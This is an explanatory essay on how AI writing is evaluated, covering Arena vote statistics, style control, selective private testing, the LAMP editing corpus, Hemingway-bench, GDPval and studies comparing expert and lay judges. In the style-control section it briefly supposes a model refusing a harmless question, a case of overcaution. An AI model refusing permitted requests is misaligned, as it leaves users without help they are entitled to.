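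To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the factor by which the gap between two scores would have to grow to match the actual votes. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70 per cent to 76 per cent.

The explanation comes from an example by the economist Gérard Debreu. People choosing between recordings of two different pieces of music mostly express a taste, but when both recordings are of the same piece, they compare the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more consistently. Votes between models seem to follow the same pattern. The more alike two models' answers were in wording and formatting, the more decisive the votes between them tended to be. Similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well.

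The size of the effect depends partly on how ties are counted. The figures above leave ties out. Related models tied more often, in 44 per cent of votes between versions compared with 35 per cent for unrelated models. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025, again without ties, gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with more uncertainty.

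Correcting for all this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so it matters little to someone choosing between companies. It matters more to a developer checking whether a new version of a model writes better than the old one, because the gap between the two scores tends to understate how strongly voters prefer the winner. Counting the direct votes between the two versions avoids the problem. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the problem might extend to reward models, most of which use the same Bradley–Terry formula. But a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, while Arena scores a model across many prompts.

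### Individual users' rankings

A single score also combines votes from people who may want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated separate rankings for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in an Arena dataset from 2023. They compared each person's ranking with the overall one, using only the models that person had voted on. The average correlation was 0.04, which is almost no relation. They concluded that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

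But Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models with Elo, the system behind SlopBench's crowd vote. With Elo, the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.04 for Bradley–Terry. They suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that the votes contain a fair amount of agreement, which showed up in the Elo rankings but was lost in the Bradley–Terry calculation. The 0.04 therefore can't measure how far people's tastes differ.

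One likely cause is that each person cast too few votes. Bradley–Terry can't give a finite score to a model that has won or lost every vote, because a more extreme score always fits the record slightly better. With three votes, even an average model has a one in four chance of such a record. Each vote compares two models, so a person who cast 25 votes across the dataset's 20 models would have only two or three votes for each.

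The Elo figure is also lower than it would be with more votes per person. The average person submitted 59 different prompts. If each prompt produced one vote and the votes were spread evenly across models, each model would appear in about six of that person's votes. A model that wins 64 per cent of its votes in the long run has a 37 per cent chance of winning three or fewer of six. Many models would therefore be ranked wrongly even if the person's taste exactly matched everyone else's.

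To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that everyone has the same taste and that the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Six votes give a model's score a standard error of about 140 points, so one person's scores would correlate with the true ones at about 100 / √(100² + 140²), or 0.58. For someone with only 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.4. A wider spread of true scores would raise both figures, and ties would lower them.

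Against that standard, 0.43 is not very low. Real differences in taste may explain some of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect match, but noise could explain much of it. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, the value expected from a random order. A better test would assign all the votes at random to 115 imaginary people and measure how closely their rankings matched the overall one. If the real people's rankings matched it much less closely, the extra disagreement would come from real differences between people.

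### Length, formatting and style control

Voters may also share preferences that have little to do with good writing. A long answer looks thorough, headings and bold type make it look organised, and a confident tone makes it sound right. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that judges' preference for the longer answer affects comparisons more than scores, and every Arena vote is a comparison. A developer could therefore raise a model's Arena rating by making its answers longer and adding bullet points.

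Arena's remedy is style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the regression that produces the scores. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = (A's score − B's score) + *c* × (difference in length) + *d* × (difference in formatting)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The votes determine the scores, *c* and *d* together. The same two models are compared on many prompts, and A's answer is longer on some of them than on others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, *c* is positive, and A's score excludes the advantage it gets from length.

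Suppose A usually writes much longer answers than B and wins 64 per cent of the votes, a lead of 100 points. If the regression finds that this difference in length is worth 60 points, A's lead falls to 40 points. A would then be expected to win about 56 per cent of the votes if both models wrote answers of the same length.

The regression gives only an estimate, because nobody has shortened A's answers and asked people to vote again. On some prompts, the longer answer wins because it is better. For example, if B refuses to answer a harmless question, its reply will be short and will probably lose. Voters are reacting to the refusal, but the regression counts the loss as evidence that they prefer longer answers.

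An example that OpenAI published to promote shorter answers also shows the difficulty of judging them. In OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a cyclist in San Francisco asks whether they can ride to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, answers in about 175 words, with bullet points for rain, wind and temperature. The newer one uses about 70 words to say that the cyclist should stay dry and to recommend a light layer for the wind. OpenAI calls the newer answer stronger because it answers the real question first and keeps only the details the rider needs. That seems right for someone who only wants to reach the beach dry. But the newer answer omits an official warning about high surf and rip currents that the older one mentions, and someone planning to swim might find that warning more useful than anything else in either answer.

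Style control can therefore remove some real quality along with the padding, and still leave some bias in place. The regression has no term for confident tone, so a model keeps any votes it wins by sounding confident. It also applies the same coefficients to every prompt, which is a problem because bullet points suit a packing list but not a letter of condolence.

Someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers with their actual length and formatting, so the plain score is a reasonable guide to what users like. The controlled score is more useful to a developer who wants to improve a model's prose, because optimizing for the plain score could teach the model to pad its answers.

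### First impressions and what users know

Surge AI, a company that sells ratings by expert writers, argues that people on Arena often spend only a few seconds comparing two answers. As a result, they reward confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrasing over coherence, restraint, originality and depth, which take longer to judge. In one story that Surge AI describes, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there, an inconsistency that a voter who skims both stories will miss.

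Surge AI gives no figures for how long voters take or how often they miss such mistakes. It also has a commercial interest, since it supplies the kind of expert that its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, relies on. The objection is still plausible for long texts, because two stories of 2,000 words each take a careful reader more than 15 minutes and Arena's voters are unpaid.

It is weaker for short texts. Someone who asks for a two-line message to their landlord can read both answers in a few seconds. The landlord won't take much longer to read the message, so it needs to make a good first impression.

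The main argument for Arena is that its voters wrote the prompts. A user who asks for a message to a landlord about a broken boiler knows who the landlord is, what has already gone wrong and whether they want to sound annoyed. An expert judge who sees only the prompt has to guess these things. The user is therefore in the best position to notice when an elegant answer misses the point.

That advantage disappears when the prompt doesn't come from a real need. Someone who asks for a poem about the moon to see what the models can do knows no more than an editor would about what the poem should achieve, and probably knows less about poetry. Even users with a real need may not be able to check the response. A tenant who asks for a summary of a lease they haven't read can tell whether the summary is clear, but not whether it leaves out the clause about repairs.

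The paper introducing Arena found that users' votes agree with expert judgement, as Bakshi and colleagues note. This is evidence that voters aren't simply careless. But agreement across all kinds of prompts could come largely from cases where one model makes an obvious mistake. Experts and users could still disagree about prose when both answers are correct.

Each vote covers a single prompt, so even a careful voter will miss the kind of repetition that SlopBench counted. Readers may enjoy a cheerful opening or a neat closing line at first but be tired of it by the fiftieth time. Arena votes can show that people like a habit when they first see it, but not whether they'll still like it a month later.

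### Private tests and uneven sampling

Singh and colleagues examined 243 models from 42 providers on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best-scoring version raises the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score comes from a limited number of votes and so contains some error. If 27 equally good versions each have a standard error of 10 points, the luckiest will score about 20 points too high on average. That would make two evenly matched models look as if one wins 53 per cent of the time. If the versions do differ in quality, choosing the best is ordinary product development, but its score will still tend to be too high because the winner was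 usually lucky as well. Retesting the chosen version with new votes would remove most of this error.

Private testing can also affect the style of the model a company releases. A company can easily make versions of one model that differ mainly in tone, length or formatting. If it releases the one with the most votes, it has selected the style that does best in quick comparisons. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use.

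They also found that some companies got far more data than others. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4 per cent of the data and Google's 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. On some days, Arena showed models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. Some of the difference arose because some companies had more models on the site, but Arena also decided how often to show each model and which to retire. It had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models named only 47.

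More votes make a score more precise, and the data can also help a company train its next model. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. This is a large gain on prompts like Arena's, but it doesn't show that the model improved at anything else. A model could make such a gain partly by learning what Arena's users ask and which style they prefer.

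Several members of the team work at Cohere, which builds language models and had submitted its own to Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than those of larger rivals. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. They contacted Arena's organisers in November 2024, and the next month Arena published a policy committing it to consistent sampling. Singh and colleagues say they still saw differences afterwards.

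"The Leaderboard Illusion" acknowledges that private testing has a legitimate use, since it lets people try models that are still in development. Its main proposals are to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps three. It also proposes that Arena choose pairings according to which scores are most uncertain. These changes would not affect what voters prefer, but they would make it harder to mistake luck or extra practice for a better model.

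### GPT-5.2 and what followed

Users also judge chatbots by complaining about them. At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's, a model from early 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing for another. He hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

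The launch announcements fit that account. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, while its announcement of GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets, presentations, code and complicated projects.

The episode shows that a model can improve at technical work while some users think its prose gets worse, and that its developer may agree with them. It doesn't show how many users thought so or how much worse the prose was. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins cites a blogger who found GPT-5.2's tone flatter, but most of the blogger's other complaints were about translation, inconsistency and mistakes in reading long documents. Surge AI's expert judges thought one version of GPT-5.2 was excellent at professional emails and marketing copy but struggled with creative work. People who used the model for different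 things could reasonably have disagreed about whether it wrote badly.

OpenAI has since changed how its models write several times. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make answers more natural and easier to read, with fewer long lists of bullet points. OpenAI also scheduled GPT-4.5 for removal from ChatGPT on 27 June 2026, which makes it harder for users to repeat the comparison behind their complaints. In August it released the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that gave the cyclist a shorter answer. OpenAI offered that example as its evidence of better prose. It also measured accuracy, and reported that this version made factual errors in 68 per cent fewer answers than GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal questions.

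GPT-6 Astra followed in September. In the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises clear, well-structured documents that match the user's own style and avoid unnecessary repetition. It quotes one customer who found the model's reports "clearer and more concise" and another who thought its messages to programmers were easier to follow. The results tables cover coding, science and computer use, among other areas, but include no score for prose. In *New AI Model* (2026), Sudowrite, which makes software for fiction writers, describes the prose as "a bit more human" than that of earlier GPT models, but says the company still has a lot to learn about how the model handles long fiction. Both companies benefit if people use the model, and neither customer quotes nor an early impression can show whether Altman's hope of beating GPT-4.5 has come true.

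A vote between two answers won't show which is better written if one has pictures and buttons and the other has only paragraphs. In October, OpenAI began moving some of ChatGPT's answers away from prose. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, describes a feature that lets GPT-6 models add charts, forms and buttons when these seem likely to help. When asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle, ChatGPT produced pictures of the main parts and a button for more detail on each, which may well be more useful than a page of instructions.

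## Grading and editing by professional writers

Editing an answer gives a developer more information than voting against it. A vote is a single judgment on several hundred words, while each edit marks the words at fault and shows what the editor would put in their place. The editor can also add a label that names the fault. Edits make it easier to tell why one text was judged better than another. Two models' answers to the same prompt usually differ in almost every sentence, so the reason for preferring one is hard to identify, but an edited text differs from its original only where the editor saw a problem.

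### The LAMP corpus

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with training in creative writing to edit paragraphs written by language models. They called the collection LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished". To get realistic tasks, they took paragraphs from well-known publications and had GPT-4o write a question that each one answered. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B then answered the question with a new paragraph. About three-quarters of the tasks came from fiction in the New Yorker, and the rest from travel writing, food writing, personal essays and an advice column. The paper analyses 1,057 paragraphs with 8,035 edits. In the later *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues reported that LAMP had 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs.

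In a trial with 200 paragraphs, eight writers described each problem they found in their own words, which produced 50 labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues merged these into seven categories, and in the main study the writers chose one for each edit.

| Category | What the writers objected to | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused words, unclear pronouns, "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28% |
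| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences, missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | Repetition, and explanations of what readers can infer | 18% |
| Cliché | Phrases and images that have lost their force through overuse | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | Ornate wording, generalities, shifts between past and present | 17% together |

The writers could also choose "other", but did so for only ten edits. The categories therefore seem to cover what bothered them, although they had studied examples of all seven before they started. The percentages describe the writing, mostly fiction, of models from 2024, which their makers have long since replaced.

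A single edit can make several changes at once. In a model's story about a night out, "Z.'s laughter grew louder, his words slurring together like a sloppy melody". The narrator and a friend, N., exchange a knowing glance, with "our concern simmering beneath the surface". The writer who edited this passage labeled it "poor sentence structure" and replaced all of it. The new version first says that Z. was drinking more and more, which readers of the original had to infer. It then describes his louder laugh and slurred words in short sentences, without comparing them to a melody. N. simply knows what the narrator is thinking, and the concern becomes a practical problem: "We were going to have to take care of him."

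The writer improved the sentence structure, but also cut a simile, supplied a missing cause and replaced a named emotion with what the two friends would have to do about it. LAMP records all of these changes as one edit in one category, so the table understates how often several faults occur together. The writer could also add facts because the story was fiction, whereas an editor who found a travel article too vague would have to ask someone what the place was like.

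Chakrabarty and colleagues had three of the writers edit the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about six. The overlap between the passages they marked averaged 0.57 on a 0-to-1 scale, but only 0.23 when the category of problem also had to match. For instance, all three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché; one of them shortened it so that the numbers stared back, and the other replaced it with an image of the numbers racing upwards. The third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it.

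All three labels are reasonable, since a cliché usually adds nothing a reader needs. The location of an edit is therefore better evidence than its label. Similarly, the copy-editors in the slop study agreed more about which passages were weak than about whether a text was slop. Another group of writers might well have produced a different table from the same paragraphs.

Edits can also help to interpret counts of a model's habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for grammatical patterns that were more common in the models' paragraphs than in the human ones. The writers changed 54 per cent of phrases built like "a sense of wonder and", but only 27 per cent of those built like "the weight of past grievances". A program that counts habits would treat the two patterns alike, but the first seems to have bothered the writers more. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the share of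 ordinary phrases that the writers changed, because with about eight edits in 205 words, some phrases must have been changed only because the writer was editing the text around them.

### Scores before and after editing

Each writer also scored both the original and the edited paragraph from 1 to 10. One writer's median score for the originals was 7 and another's was 2, so Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted the scores to give every writer the same average and spread. After adjustment, the original fiction averaged 4.5 for all three models. The original non-fiction averaged 5.2 for GPT-4o and Claude and 5.0 for Llama, which was not a significant difference.

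With roughly 300 paragraphs per model, a real gap of half a point would probably have shown up. The writers apparently saw no difference in quality between models that differed clearly on tests of reasoning. But the finding applies to single paragraphs, and a longer story might have exposed differences in planning or consistency. The adjustment also makes the scores relative, so an average of 4.5 does not mean the writers thought the prose was mediocre.

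Writers tended to edit paragraphs with lower original scores more heavily, but the correlation between the score and the number of characters changed was only −0.31, so the amount of editing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. A heavily edited paragraph isn't necessarily bad, because some writers rewrite everything and others make only a few important changes.

The scores after editing are weak evidence of improvement, since the writers scored their own edits. In a better test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph without knowing where each came from. The versions were the original, a writer's edit, and a revision by the model that wrote the original, guided by examples of the writers' edits. No one ranked a paragraph they had seen before. The writer's edit came first in 65 per cent of 600 rankings, and the original came last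 in about 60 per cent. The models' revisions fell in between, with an average rank of 1.99. That average was the same whether a writer or the model had chosen the passages to revise, which suggests that these models could find weak passages well enough but often failed to write good replacements.

The rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.505, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Chakrabarty and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which is generous because only three judges ranked each set, and W averages 0.33 when three judges rank at random. With three judges, a W of 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.26 between two judges' rankings. The preference for edited text is clear over hundreds of rankings, but one writer's ranking of a set predicts another writer's poorly.

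### Hemingway-bench

Hemingway-bench, the leaderboard by Surge AI, uses comparisons instead of edits, but its judges explain their choices. They include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy-editors who had already done well on hundreds of tasks for the company. Some of the prompts are everyday requests, such as a bedtime story, a business document or an email to a landlord. Others are deliberately hard, such as a request for writing in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. At its launch, the benchmark drew on more than 5,000 blind comparisons. For each one, the judges chose between two answers, scored their overall quality and rated them on eight further qualities:

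- grasp of what the user implied
- creativity
- writing quality
- truthfulness
- coherence
- instruction following
- verbosity
- humour

The top three models in the first ranking were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By April 2026, Surge AI's *Leaderboards* showed Gemini 3.1 Pro first. In August 2026, Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranked 35 models, with Claude Fable 5 first. The table shows some of these models.

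| Place in August | Model | August score (95% interval) | April score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1118 (1097–1139) | – |
| 2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1075 (1053–1097) | – |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1069 (1053–1085) | 1093 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 (1040–1082) | – |
| 9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1053 (1038–1068) | 1088 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1046 (1029–1062) | 1064 |
| 23 | GPT-5.2 Chat | 991 (975–1007) | 1029 |
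| 30 | GPT-5.2 | 955 (930–980) | 990 |
| 35 | Nova 2 Pro | 754 (724–784) | – |

On the Elo scale used in chess, Fable 5's lead of 43 points means that judges can be expected to prefer it to Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 56 per cent of comparisons, and the lead is larger than the likely error. The eight models in second to ninth place are within 22 points of each other, too close to rank with confidence. All 12 models on the April list had lower scores in August, by between 18 and 42 points. Their writing may not have changed, because the scores are relative and stronger models had joined the list. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if they are from the same date.

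In the ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol was 70 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Chat, so professional writers should prefer Sol about 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models seem to have improved since Altman admitted the mistake with GPT-5.2. The ranking doesn't include GPT-4.5, the model he hoped to beat, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

The judges' explanations are more useful to a developer than the scores. In one task, a woman wants a text message to tell her partner that she is leaving him. She will take Pancake, apparently a pet, and leave the children with him. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro wrote a long message with headings and numbered reasons, and promised him "plenty of time with the kids". The judge pointed out that this contradicts her plan. The message is seriously unclear, because he would not know from it who was looking after his children that evening. The winning answer, by GPT-5.2 Chat, made clear in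 four short paragraphs who would have the children.

The judge also praised the winner for leaving out insults, but it left out the woman's examples too, including the wedding they were late for because he wouldn't pay for parking. The judge could only guess whether she was glad of that or wanted him to know exactly what he had done.

A judge who chooses between whole texts can miss faults in the better one, as another comparison shows. The prompt asked for a quiet story about a man who helps a neighbour look for a cat, with much "left unsaid". The judge much preferred the version by Claude Opus 4.5 and called the other generic. But the preferred version's last paragraph states the story's point outright: "Some things, he had come to understand, were not meant to be found." A writer working on LAMP would probably have cut that line as unnecessary exposition. The judge's preference alone doesn't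 tell the developer about this fault.

Besides expert ratings, Surge AI sells training data and practice environments for AI models. It advertises them on the leaderboard page, and the companies it ranks are likely buyers. Outsiders can't easily check the ranking because Surge AI does not report how many judges took part or how often judges agreed when they compared the same pair. If a few people made most of the comparisons, the published intervals could be too narrow, because one judge's taste would count many times. The ranking also gives only an overall score for each model, so a company that cares more about coherence than humour can't look up a rating for coherence.

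### Workplace documents

Most studies with expert judges use fiction, in which a writer may have good reasons to be indirect. Readers of a legal memo or a sales report want to find and understand the main point quickly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on this kind of work. People with long experience in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, supplied any files needed, and produced the finished documents themselves. Other experts in the same occupation then compared each document with a model's version, without being told which was which.

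In that study, graders thought the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced a document at least as good as the human one in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the figure was 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. It is hard to tell how much of this very large improvement in workplace documents comes from better writing, because graders also judged calculations, layout and whether the model had delivered the right files.

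Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons by the main fault in each losing document. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the most common fault was not following the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply a file they had promised, or ignored the data they were given. For GPT-5, the most common fault was formatting. They counted each loss under only one fault, even if a report was both inaccurate and badly organised, so the results can't show how often poor structure or unclear sentences contributed to a loss.

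Layout affected the grades. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to look at images of its pages before submitting them, avoid unnecessary words and check its work against the task. They also had it produce four versions and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from shorter text or from choosing among four versions, but black squares on a page also make its prose hard to judge.

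Models did much worse when the result was plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14 per cent of plain-text comparisons and GPT-5 won 22 per cent. Claude's win rate was 46 per cent for PDFs and 48 per cent for slides. Attractive pages may have impressed the graders, while plain text left them only the prose to judge. The plain-text tasks may also have been harder, since different occupations produce different kinds of file, as Patwardhan and colleagues warn. Telling these explanations apart would require showing graders the same words with and without the layout.

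Two experts who graded the same document agreed 71 per cent of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one picks a winner and the other declares a tie. Much of that agreement could be chance. If graders preferred the human document in 50 per cent of cases and the model's in 40 per cent, and called the rest ties, two people choosing at random at those rates would score 51 per cent. On the kappa scale, which corrects for chance, 71 per cent would then be about 0.4, no better than experts often achieve with short stories. A document that loses a comparison can still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a set of GPT-5 documents that had lost, 23 per cent of the new ratings favoured the model's version, about half called it acceptable but weaker than the human one, and 29 per cent called it unfit for use or worse.

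The graders may also have guessed which documents came from models. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader with a low opinion of machine writing could have recognized these signs and marked those documents down.

### Unstated criteria and shifting standards

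If experts disagree because they apply different rules, it might help to ask them what their rules are. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry to describe their criteria for scoring business proposals. The experts had scored qualities such as technical soundness, specificity and market size, which are mostly matters of content, but judging them raises the same problem as judging writing. Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

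The researchers used a method that alters a small part of a model's internal settings. When they gave the model only an expert's professional background, it matched between 20 and 39 per cent of that expert's scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria improved the match for one expert, made no difference for another and worsened it for the other seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. Adding examples of the experts' reasoning didn't solve the problem either.

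Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. This is plausible, but their experiment is a weak test of it. The model was small and old, and the method was meant for correcting facts, not teaching taste. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may have described how they thought they ought to judge rather than how they did. A better test would be to give one expert's criteria to another and see whether the second could predict the first one's scores.

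The model matched the experts' scores far better on some qualities than on others. Averaged over the experts, it matched more than a third of the scores for technical soundness but only 4 per cent of those for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain this by saying that some qualities are visible in the text while others need outside knowledge. Market size doesn't fit that explanation, because it was among the easiest qualities to match even though they had earlier listed it as one that often requires outside knowledge.

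Experts may also disagree with themselves. About three months after the first round, Lin and colleagues asked for new scores on some of the proposals. Of these scores, 37.5 per cent stayed the same, 25 per cent fell by a point and 37.5 per cent rose by a point. Lin and colleagues do not give the number of scores, but all three percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. If there were only eight, the true share that stay the same could be anywhere from about 10 to 75 per cent. The result is a reason to check whether experts' standards drift, but it does not measure how much they do. It is somewhat reassuring that no score moved by more than one point.

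More judges and repeated grading would reduce these problems, but experts' time is expensive. A LAMP writer earned 100 dollars for editing 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine for each task and model. For 220 tasks, that is 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Few developers could afford this for every new version.

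Paying professional editors is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows what is wrong with a model's prose, because once editors have identified its bad habits, a program can count them. A developer that uses experts to track progress can, at little extra cost, include some texts from the previous round in the new batch. If the editors score those old texts higher than before, the new model's higher score may be due only to more lenient grading.

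## Experiments in which experts and ordinary readers judge the same texts

Arena's voters and the writers who edited the LAMP paragraphs judged different texts under different rules, so comparing their results can't show how much the judgments depend on who the judges are. A fairer comparison asks experts and ordinary readers the same question about the same texts. Several studies have given both groups the same texts, but in some of them other conditions differed between the groups.

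### Early evidence from translation

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before chatbots became popular. They often relied on crowd workers, untrained people who do small paid tasks online, to judge translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting this practice used older systems, so their findings might not hold for better ones.

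Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators and crowd workers rate the same translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect meaning and grammar. The professionals gave three human translations from English into German average scores of 5.16, 4.90 and 4.32, and the best machine translation 3.95. The crowd workers gave the human translations 5.31, 5.20 and 5.04, and the best machine translation 5.11, higher than one of the human translations. The crowd workers also barely distinguished good translations from bad ones. Their averages for all ten translations fell within half a point of each other, while the professionals' spanned almost two points.

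In translation, only someone who checks the original carefully can spot a mistranslation, so part of the professionals' advantage was in judging content rather than prose. But experts also seem to have an advantage with text that a model writes from scratch. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that Karpinska and colleagues (2021) needed English teachers to tell human text from machine text. It also cites a finding that crowd workers tend to judge machine-written text more by its form than its content.

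### Fifty authors, imitated by writers and models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) ran a much fuller comparison using literary prose. They hired 28 writers, of whom 27 had taken or were taking an MFA, the usual American postgraduate degree in creative writing. The writers chose whom to imitate from a list of 50 acclaimed authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Sally Rooney, and wrote excerpts of 200 to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a content outline based on a real passage by that author. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 excerpts.

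Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, and each wrote one excerpt per author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paired each human excerpt with a model's excerpt on the same content.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. For each author, they trained a separate version of GPT-4o to turn these descriptions back into the author's own words, leaving out the passage that the writers had imitated. Each version wrote one excerpt, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human imitations of that author, which made 90 pairs.

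The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, though none judged their own work. The researchers recruited 131 lay judges through the survey platform Prolific, all with college degrees and born in the United States or Britain. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair without knowing where the texts came from, and the majority in each group decided that group's result. They judged writing quality from the two excerpts alone, but for style they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The table shows how often each group preferred the model's text.

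| Question and type of model | Pairs | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted | 150 | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned | 90 | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness in style, prompted | 150 | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness in style, fine-tuned | 90 | 81.1% | 80.0% |

When the models had only the instructions, experts thought the human text was better written in 82.7 per cent of pairs. Lay judges, answering the same question about the same excerpts, thought so in 44.0 per cent. After fine-tuning, both groups more often preferred the model's text.

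The results for the prompted models don't support the claim in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing". Lay judges preferred the human text in 66 of 150 pairs, or 44 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 52 per cent includes an even split. In their detailed results, Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe the lay preference in this condition as weak or unclear.

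The experts' preference for fine-tuned text is also less certain than it looks. If all 90 pairs were independent, the interval around 62.2 per cent would run from 52 to 72 per cent. But the pairs contain only 30 model excerpts, and a particularly good one could win all three of its comparisons. If each excerpt's three comparisons always had the same result, there would in effect be only 30 observations, and the interval would run from about 45 to 80 per cent. The correct interval is somewhere between these two. The lay preference for fine-tuned text would be clear even with only 30 observations.

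Chakrabarty and Dhillon also suggest that after fine-tuning, even trained writers can't distinguish machine writing from human writing. Their experiment didn't test this, because it asked the judges which text they preferred, not which one a machine had written. The experts chose the model's imitation as closer in style 81 per cent of the time, so they could evidently tell the two texts apart, even if they didn't know which one the model had written.

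### What more lay readers changed

A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used the same excerpts and experts but expanded the lay group to 516 people. About 20 lay readers judged each pair instead of five, and the analysis counted every vote separately rather than taking the majority.

With so many more votes, lay readers did show a mild preference for the prompted models, choosing their text for writing quality about 57 per cent of the time. In a New York Times quiz that the companion paper cites, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine-written passages, though these readers had chosen to take a quiz about AI.

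The larger sample also showed that a gap between lay readers and experts remained after fine-tuning. Lay readers chose the fine-tuned text in 70 per cent of votes on quality and experts in 58 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The smaller study had found no statistically significant gap after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cut the gap from about 30 percentage points to 12, mostly by changing how the experts voted.

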